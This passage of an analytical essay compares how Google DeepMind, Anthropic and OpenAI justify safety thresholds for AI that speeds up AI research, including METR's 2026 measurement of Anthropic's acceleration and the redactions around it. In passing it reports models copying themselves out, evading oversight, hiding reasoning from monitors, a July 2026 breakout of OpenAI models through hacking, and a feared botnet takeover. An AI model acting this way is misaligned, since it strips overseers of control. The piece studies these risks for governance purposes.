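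The argument for the automation level depends more on theft, because the catastrophe it describes involves AI "wielded by threat actors". If the weights stay at Google, the harm has to come from another source, such as a customer, an employee or the AI itself. Google DeepMind hints at the AI itself when it writes that unrestricted access could give this power to an actor "(or AI systems)". It also notes that security helps stop a model from copying itself to outside computers.

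Google DeepMind gives no evidence that society will adapt more slowly than AI improves. Its own safety work may well speed up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the company's plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful AI. It also calls for safeguards that the company can put in place quickly, because such systems could plausibly exist by 2030. Legislatures and regulators have no comparable plan. Google DeepMind's focus on society is therefore a better basis for the argument than OpenAI's focus on its own oversight, which AI can more easily accelerate.

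However, the recommended safeguards don't address the part of the argument that applies even if nobody steals the model weights. Securing the weights gives legislators no extra time. Google DeepMind may test its models more often if progress becomes too fast for its safety margins, but this would only help the company keep up, not governments.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to addressing society's ability to govern AI in its provision on disclosure. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with the authorities. But if a well-guarded and well-behaved model doubled the pace of AI progress, the company could judge that it had dealt with the risk and tell the authorities nothing under this provision, even though governments would have only half the time to prepare.

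### From misuse to misalignment

Google DeepMind's explanation of the danger has changed considerably since 2024. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published that May, covered four fields: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. This made Google DeepMind the first of the three companies to give AI research its own category. OpenAI still grouped it with autonomy, and Anthropic did not have an AI research threshold until October.

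By early 2025, Google DeepMind's stated concern was that people could misuse models that speed up AI progress, leading to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models" (quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, 2025). This argument is about proliferation and doesn't involve models acting on their own. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, did address models that deceive their developers, but its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists deceptive alignment as a separate risk from misuse (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025).

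Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, kept the point about proliferation and added two more. Models that can accelerate AI research might be better at undermining human control, and they might encourage developers to deploy models more widely and therefore at higher risk. The deployment point is the closest Google DeepMind has come to an argument about racing. A developer with a very productive automated researcher has a strong incentive to give it more work and more access. But that incentive would exist even without competitors, and Google DeepMind didn't mention any.

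In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the concern as models that could accelerate AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels". They didn't say what that pace would destabilise, and the framework itself doesn't use the word "destabilizing". They could have meant governments, markets or relations between countries. Five months later, Anthropic was more specific about a similar idea, naming the global balance of power.

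The announcement is clearer about loss of control. Flynn and colleagues wrote that models at these levels could act without direction, and that developers would probably build them into the processes they use to develop and deploy AI. A misaligned model would then be well placed to interfere with its successors or the company's safeguards.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged misalignment and ML R&D into one field and removed the paragraph with the three reasons. It now writes that AI research capabilities may heighten "misalignment, misuse and structural risks", without explaining how. The reasoning in the security column is almost unchanged, so the company still explains the risk of theft in some detail but mentions loss of control without explaining it. Readers have to go back to the September announcement to learn why automated research makes human control harder.

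### What the merger changed

Version 3.0 had a separate section on misalignment with two levels, which Google DeepMind called illustrative. A model reached the first level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reached the second if the company couldn't rule this out even by monitoring what the model wrote, including its reasoning.

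Google DeepMind kept only the first level in version 3.1, as a Tracked Capability Level, a new type of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses the risk of misalignment and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. The level it dropped had no safeguard beyond a note about future research, but it described a problem that has since become more pressing, as OpenAI's tests of Astra show.

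*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI's team writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the earlier threshold but calls its definition notably vague. The author notes that Google DeepMind doesn't say which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold, and considers it arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

Under the new structure, Google DeepMind expects misalignment risks to begin around the tracked level and possibly become severe at the AI research levels. This ordering makes sense if the worst form of loss of control is a model that corrupts its successors. But a stealthy model that is good at hacking might cause severe damage without being able to replace a research team. The breakout of OpenAI's models in July 2026, for example, depended more on skill at hacking than at AI research. The incident is a reason to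 doubt Google DeepMind's ordering, but it doesn't refute it, because the damage was far from catastrophic.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework strengthens the safeguards against loss of control by changing which internal deployments need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For models at either AI research level, version 3.0 required a safety case before large-scale internal deployments. Version 3.1 requires one before high-risk internal deployments, and gives automating ML R&D as one of two examples. A small team would therefore need an approved safety case before having such a model run its research.

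The rule works well for the automation level, which depends on what a model can do, but less well for the acceleration level, which a model reaches only after developers have used it to speed up research. Google DeepMind might therefore not write the safety case until after deployment, unless an alert threshold had prompted it to start earlier.

### Structural risks

Google DeepMind uses the term "structural risks" five times in version 3.1 but never defines it. The new glossary defines more than twenty other terms, and one of those definitions relies on the term "structural risks".

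In discussions of AI risk, the term usually means harm from the way AI changes incentives and relationships among people, companies and states, even if nobody misuses a system and none malfunctions. A common example is developers cutting back on testing because their rivals do. Some writers also include a shift of power toward whoever controls the technology.

If Google DeepMind uses "structural risks" in this sense, the term covers racing and perhaps concentration of power. But the framework does not define the term or mention either concern, so neither is among the company's stated reasons. The framework cites *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* for safeguards against misuse and misalignment, but not to define structural risks.

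Google DeepMind's safeguards don't suggest that it was thinking about competitors cutting corners or Google becoming too powerful. The company says a safety case for AI research may rest on how effective its safeguards are, how its model tends to behave and how severe related incidents have been. None of this would show whether either problem was occurring. SL3 may include controls that stop any one person from getting access alone, which would make a secret takeover harder. However, the company presents these controls as protection for the weights and doesn't discuss an executive who has the authority to approve access.

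The broader claim about society's ability to manage AI risks is also less specific than it sounds. Google DeepMind calls AI research a "cross-cutting risk factor", meaning it could worsen several other dangers. Anthropic makes a similar claim but lists the threats it means, whereas Google DeepMind leaves one of its three routes to harm undefined. The critique of version 3.1 mentions in passing that the company could better justify its chosen levels, and this claim is the clearest example.

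### Security that everyone has to adopt

For the automation level, Google DeepMind recommends SL4 but says the frontier AI field "as a whole" must adopt it. Elsewhere, the framework says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief can steal from the one with the weakest security.

Suppose four companies have automated researchers, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing the weights over some period. The chance that at least one of them does is 59 per cent. If one company pays the full cost of SL4 and cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 50 per cent, a reduction of less than a sixth. If all four do so, it falls to 8 per cent.

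The argument is much weaker for the first company to build an automated AI researcher. While no other company has one, thieves cannot steal one elsewhere, so cutting the company's own risk of theft from 20 per cent to 2 per cent removes nine-tenths of the total risk. A thief would also gain the largest advantage over everyone else during that period. Google DeepMind makes no exception for this case, whereas Anthropic promises to hold itself to a stronger safety argument if it has a clear lead.

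The clause also does little to address dangers that don't involve theft. If Google's research runs faster than its staff can supervise, SL4 security at other companies doesn't help them keep up.

Google DeepMind argues that strong security at one company would do little good whether or not it slowed that company down, so this reasoning is similar to a racing argument but not the same. Google DeepMind repeatedly raises the concern that security could hinder innovation, but accepts that drawback for the automation level.

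Google DeepMind hasn't promised to reach SL4. It can continue to develop and deploy a model at either AI research level if the weights have the recommended security, or if it judges lesser security to be adequate. It could base that judgement on, for example, what other developers apply to similar models. If every rival stayed at SL2, Google DeepMind could decide that SL2 was enough for an automated researcher. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk is stricter because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry without promising to reach it itself.

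A third option lets Google DeepMind accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Taken literally, this would let the company give everyone the unrestricted access that it warns could be catastrophic. The company uses the same wording for its misuse thresholds, so it may not have had automated researchers in mind.

### What the Gemini reports conclude

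Google DeepMind has not announced that any Gemini model has reached either level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, reached none of the framework's critical levels. The company's most recent detailed assessment is the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Argon was the only Gemini 4 model listed on its *Model cards* page in late November.

Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which implies that Argon is below the acceleration level. It also reported that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved, which implies that Argon is below the automation level.

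Parts of the research can speed up dramatically before the "end-to-end" pace does. If AI does a quarter of a project's work five times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project still takes 80 per cent of the original time. The acceleration level also counts only speed-ups that have already happened, so Google DeepMind could expect a dramatic one within months and still correctly report that its model was below the threshold.

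The Argon report also moves the assessment of AI research into a chapter called "Loss of Control". In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), machine-learning research was one of four main areas of risk, and misalignment was still treated as exploratory.

This goes further than the merger in version 3.1, where the stated reasons still mostly concern theft. It probably reflects regulation as well as a change of mind. The report's four fields are weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that OpenAI used in the framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations. Google DeepMind has no separate framework for regulators, so its one set of documents has to serve them as well as the company's own purposes. The critique of version 3.1 tentatively welcomes the lack of a separate framework.

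Outsiders can do little to check these conclusions. According to the critique, Google DeepMind doesn't explain when it would involve external experts or what information they would get, and its brief section on governance doesn't identify who can block a deployment. The Argon report has a separate heading for independent testing under weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but not in its assessment of the AI research levels. As with OpenAI's one-fifth test, outsiders would need internal records, in this case Google DeepMind's, to judge whether the company's research had sped up.

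## Anthropic's November 2026 finding that its threshold was met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in its current ones. It also warned that people might lose track of research that AI was speeding up. That danger is closer to OpenAI's reason for its threshold than to the shift in global power that Anthropic cites in its own policy.

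### The Risk Report of August 2026

Three months earlier, Anthropic still considered itself below the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models up to 15 July and has a section on the risks from automated research. The company rated these risks "low" but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from ai.rud.is for readers in cybersecurity.

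Anthropic said it was less sure because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The problem was worst for Model 2, a stronger model that the company had no plans to release.

Anthropic therefore relied more on evidence from its own staff's work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, and that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In its review of the February report, METR had recommended larger staff surveys with finer-grained answers, and measures that would give earlier notice of progress. It had also found that Anthropic counted one employee's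 missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic assessed the danger from misaligned models in a different section. It claimed there, among other things, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which is relevant to Forethought's scenario of secretly loyal models. The published evidence about automated research concerned how much the work had sped up, which was very close to the threshold. Zinner reports that leading indicators, which change before the effect appears in finished models, pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

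METR read the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), describes the difference. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, a year at double the pace multiplies effective computing power by 81; at 1.97 times the pace, the multiple would be about 76. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

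METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Risk could be low even if the models had crossed the threshold, because doubling the pace of research does not in itself hurt anyone. METR calls this an "early warning threshold", which fits the defense of using growth alone as an alarm. But an alarm has to go off early, and if Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so. At double speed, almost eight months of normal progress would happen in that time.

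Mowshowitz approved of Anthropic's decision to estimate both the total and the marginal risk from its models in the August report. Like OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, the marginal estimate is less reassuring for automated research than for weapons, because a rival's acceleration gives nobody more time to prepare. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review. METR reviewed this section as part of a wider study it was already carrying out inside Anthropic.

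### How METR measured the speed-up

METR published that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it in detail. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power for training, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

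The evaluators compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the amount of earlier progress that would fit into a year.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Earlier progress in one year |
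|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it | About 24 months (16 to 36) |
| Main analysis of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 months |

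The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also changes with how difficult the tasks are assumed to be, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Anthropic had already doubled its pace. METR gives two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making later gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparisons based on those benchmarks could hide some of its progress. The first explanation would lower the estimate for Anthropic, while the second would leave it roughly unchanged.

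METR's main advantage over outside observers was access to scores for models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic jumped once, with its Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

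METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

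Most of the evidence so far concerns AI that helps people rather than replacing them. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models close to the top scores, and that gains on well-specified tasks may not carry over to open-ended work. News reports tended to omit this qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens with the simpler statement that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

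The study provides less evidence on whether safety work is also speeding up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The argument from lagging safeguards depends on how fast both safeguards and capabilities advance, and METR measured only the speed of capabilities. A figure for computing power would have been some of the first independent data on the speed of safety work, though not enough to determine it, since much of that work needs people or institutions.

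### Whether Anthropic had already doubled its pace

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already, because capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before and AI was probably the main reason that pace had continued.

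METR's central figures do not quite establish that the threshold was met. The policy requires the pace of progress to be double both the fastest earlier pace and the pace Anthropic would expect today without much help from AI. If progress is now twice as fast as in the earlier period and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. The current pace would then be only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. The comparison with the fastest earlier pace might also fail. METR mentioned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the company had once sustained a pace a quarter above that period's average, its current pace would be only 1.6 times that faster pace.

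These calculations could also understate AI's contribution. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed instead of rising by a fifth, and the ratio would then be two or more. The observed data therefore don't settle whether the ratio has reached two. This may be why Anthropic based its finding on forecasts, as its policy permits.

Cotra also estimated how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labour to double overall progress. If AI speeds up improvements in research methods but not the supply of chips, she estimates, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the true speed-up is uncertain. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, multiplying the labour by four only doubles the rate of discovery, so improving methods two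 to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate of the current boost to labour to about tenfold.

That is close to what employees reported in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that labour and computing power matter equally. In the kind of formula she uses, a threefold gain in methods needs nine times the labour if labour's exponent is 0.5, but about five times if it is 0.7 and almost forty times if it is 0.3.

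Cotra is more concerned that the acceleration could compound. A better model speeds up work on the next one, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding is relevant to Anthropic's test, which also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. But by Cotra's own reasoning, if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help researchers more each month just to maintain the doubled pace. Any further acceleration depends on how quickly the models improve as research assistants.

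### From "may imminently meet" to a determination

Anthropic changed its account several times in just over two weeks. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
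| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration in the past until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

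The last two statements, made a day apart, are compatible because they are about different things. The system card assesses one model, Mythos 5.2, which did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers and so did not pass the replacement test. The acceleration test concerns the pace of progress across models, and to meet it, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of that pace. A company might build a series of models that each fall well short of replacing its staff but arrive twice as quickly as before.

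In the second amendment, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Its finding was about the company's research as a whole, and the new text identified no particular model, so the removal doesn't mean that Anthropic had designated one.

Relying on expectations makes sense because much of the evidence, as Anthropic wrote in the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score reflects research from months earlier, so a company that waits for several scores to confirm a faster trend will act on old information. If the threshold is meant as an alarm, it should be based on a forecast, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe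 in public.

Anthropic made the finding in a prospectus. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, which is a reason to disclose early. Investors also learn from the disclosure that the company's research is moving exceptionally fast, which may make its shares more attractive. Neither motive makes the finding wrong, but a company writing only for regulators or safety researchers would probably have explained its forecasts more fully. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had said in the system card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

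### What the finding set in motion

The finding had few automatic consequences. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. The measures its policy attaches to this threshold, such as a central record of critical AI development, are plans the company was already pursuing. Anthropic did not have to reach SL4 security or bind its chief executive, because it only recommends those steps.

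The finding also made Appendix A more relevant, since its promises to delay apply when Anthropic has a model past the threshold or is about to have one. But those promises also depend on clear evidence about competitors, and METR's study of a single company provides little of that. A week later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. High is a lower threshold than Anthropic's, but the rating makes it harder to argue that no competitor will soon meet the higher one.

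Anthropic's most visible step afterwards was to pause general releases at the end of November, saying that safety measures needed to keep up. The pause only partly addresses lagging safeguards. It gives outsiders more time before they face a new model, but it does not by itself stop Anthropic's researchers from using that model to build the next one, and the acceleration comes from that internal use.

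### The danger as Anthropic described it to investors

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that, as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where no person or group could easily understand and control them. One concern is that safeguards would fall behind because oversight fails to keep up with the research. Another is that the loss of control could go further if the AI systems doing the research also had aims of their own. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development records for suspicious insiders, human or AI, addresses both concerns.

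The most useful part of the filing for judging this argument is Anthropic's admission of 2 November that its research had sped up significantly and that it had noticed only afterwards. Its policies had previously asserted that progress might outpace its ability to evaluate models. The admission supports the first premise, that safeguards lag, at least for measurement, but not the second, that the gap lasts long enough for serious harm, since nobody has linked the missed acceleration to any harm.

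Anthropic may still be concerned about the balance of power. A prospectus covers risks to the company and its shareholders, which include losing control of its own research, whereas a shift in power between states is a risk to everyone. But the evidence behind the finding indicates how fast one company is advancing, and almost nothing about which countries would gain from automated research or whether others could respond in time.

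### Keeping the evidence from rivals

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's study, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

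The frameworks' arguments about proliferation mostly concern someone who steals a model's weights or misuses a model through ordinary access. The redactions guard against a different risk, that competitors might learn how Anthropic speeds up its research. A rival that knew which parts of training had gained most from AI could direct its own models there without stealing anything, so SL4 security for model weights would not prevent this.

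The concern is closer to racing, but only if one assumes that faster rivals make the world less safe. Anthropic may well believe this, since a competitor with weaker safeguards would then reach dangerous capabilities sooner. But a company with no interest in safety would also keep such details secret. In a reply that Brinsa takes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was difficult to tell by how much.

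Secrecy of this kind makes some of the other dangers worse. Governments need early and precise information about faster progress to prepare for it, and outsiders need to know how large a developer's lead is if that lead could become dangerous. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, the delay between an internal advance and its disclosure becomes the only period in which oversight could make a difference. His argument is persuasive for the overall pace of progress, which Anthropic could disclose without revealing its methods and did let METR publish. It is weaker for the details of algorithms and training, because disclosing them might speed up the process that worries him.

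METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. That judgement had some weaknesses. The evaluators worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. One of them had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also noted that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions. It criticised the redactions anyway, but other evaluators in its position might not.

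Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a study at all, and credited Anthropic with allowing it. He was surprised that so many people, including METR's own staff, had not expected such a speed-up, since the labs had long warned of one. He also supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would answer much of the criticism without helping competitors, provided that Congress kept the material confidential. Lawmakers could then read the forecasts behind the November finding whether or not Anthropic let evaluators back in.

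## What the companies say outside their frameworks

In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays and policy proposals on the dangers of automated AI research. As in their frameworks, they worried most about safeguards falling behind. They also said competition was causing haste, and warned that a few people could gain extreme power. In their frameworks, OpenAI gives neither reason for its self-improvement thresholds, and Anthropic gives only a shift in power between countries.

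### Why safeguards might not keep up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for slower AI progress so that risk prevention could keep up. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also cited the July breakout of OpenAI's models, and feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

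Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the botnet marks such a level, a delay that long would take a severe slowdown. Suppose the whole frontier is moving at about twice its earlier pace, as METR found for Anthropic. A danger 6 months away would then be 12 months away at the earlier pace, so returning to that pace would delay it by only 6 months. To delay it by a year, developers would have to slow to two-thirds of the earlier pace, and to delay it by two years, to two-fifths.

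The frameworks never explain why safeguards would not speed up as much as capabilities, but the companies' public statements partly do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic now also has an automated reviewer, but found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

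OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) why monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages in training, which can teach models to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI conceded that it could not assume safety work would keep pace and did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

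Pachocki also gives a reason to doubt that slowing capabilities would help safety much. Some of the field's main safety methods came out of work on capabilities. Reasoning models, for example, made it possible to monitor written reasoning. Amodei answers that today's models already offer plenty to study. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

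Anthropic's best evidence that AI can speed up safety work is an experiment in which its models far outperformed two human researchers. But Anthropic also reports limitations that weaken this evidence. The models' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

The case that governments will fall behind is simpler and rests on how slowly political institutions move. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. Google DeepMind's claim about society's ability to manage AI risks lacks this kind of support.

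Anthropic describes a way people could lose control of AI that does not depend on speed. The rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Anthropic treats this as one of several possibilities. Models might instead solve the alignment problem or be wise enough to stop.

### Competition as a cause of haste

Both companies admit that competition affects what they do. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". The company could have made its models better at mathematics research, but gave that lower priority because self-improvement and automated safety research seemed more urgent. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) blames competitive pressure for this choice and would rather have AI that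 is worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or medicine.

Pachocki's argument about racing is more specific than the one either company gives in its framework. He describes pressure to build the one capability that OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds cover, whereas pressure to cut corners on testing applies to every dangerous capability. But he calls racing forward at all costs absurd and doubts that greatly accelerating research is the right collective choice, at least in the short term.

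Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" that worsens AI's risks. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described an opposing "race to the top", in which one company's good practices lead others to copy them. His main evidence is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This shows that rivals respond to improvements that are easy to make and attract staff, but it is weak evidence that they would copy a practice that requires a large sacrifice, such as slowing down.

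Amodei concedes that a race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field, which implies that Anthropic's own success is part of the problem. On its recursive self-improvement page, however, the company also repeats its collective action argument against pausing alone.

### Competition as a protection against concentrated power

On 30 November, OpenAI described competition more favourably, writing in *People must remain in control of the future* that it drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". In September, Pachocki had warned that power could become extremely concentrated once a few people with a large computer could do what used to take thousands of experts. His warning resembles Forethought's argument that automation replaces the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In another statement of its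 principles, OpenAI included companies, along with governments and individuals, among those that should not hold concentrated power.

Close competition can give rivals a reason to hurry, but it can also keep any one of them from dominating. Automated research makes this protection less dependable because the same lead in time represents more progress when research is faster. A rival six months behind the leader is half a year's worth of progress behind at the normal pace, but two and a half years' worth behind at five times that pace.

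By the same reasoning, a slowdown that applied to everyone would shrink the leader's advantage even if the companies' order stayed the same. Neither company makes this argument in *When AI builds itself* or *An Alien Mind*, though it would connect their worries about speed and power. Competition among a few companies would still leave the public dependent on them, and would not restrain a government that could direct them all.

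Anthropic's leaders write more about power between countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) doubted that social and political systems were mature enough to wield the power that AI would bring. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he opposed boosting China's AI industry during a critical period, but also saw potential for abuse within democracies and wanted guardrails for everyone. Anthropic added the global balance of power to its framework a month after the essay, and the timing suggests that the same concern may have motivated both.

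Both companies want the United States to lead in AI. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown could preserve the country's lead, and in November he rejected a complete stop partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in July that no single country should dominate the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). But he wanted the United States to lead the forum that would set the rules and share the technology with those who follow them.

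### The spread of dangerous AI

Proliferation is central to Google DeepMind's explanation but less prominent in these statements. *When AI builds itself*, *An Alien Mind* and *Research acceleration* do not discuss what a thief could do with an automated researcher. Amodei warns of misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism and wants to keep controls on exports to China, but these concerns are about AI in general.

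Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI as dangerous systems spread. He also thinks there is a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models available. The argument is reasonable for software, where a stronger model can find weaknesses before an attacker does. It is also open to abuse, since every developer can call its next model a defence against everyone else's. Pachocki says the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness.

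### What they ask others to do

Both companies ask governments and rivals for measures that go beyond their own frameworks.

| Company | Proposal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's | Anthropic has begun; governments would require it of the rest |
| Anthropic | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with government help where the law gets in the way |
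| Anthropic | Coordinate with China while keeping export controls | The US government |
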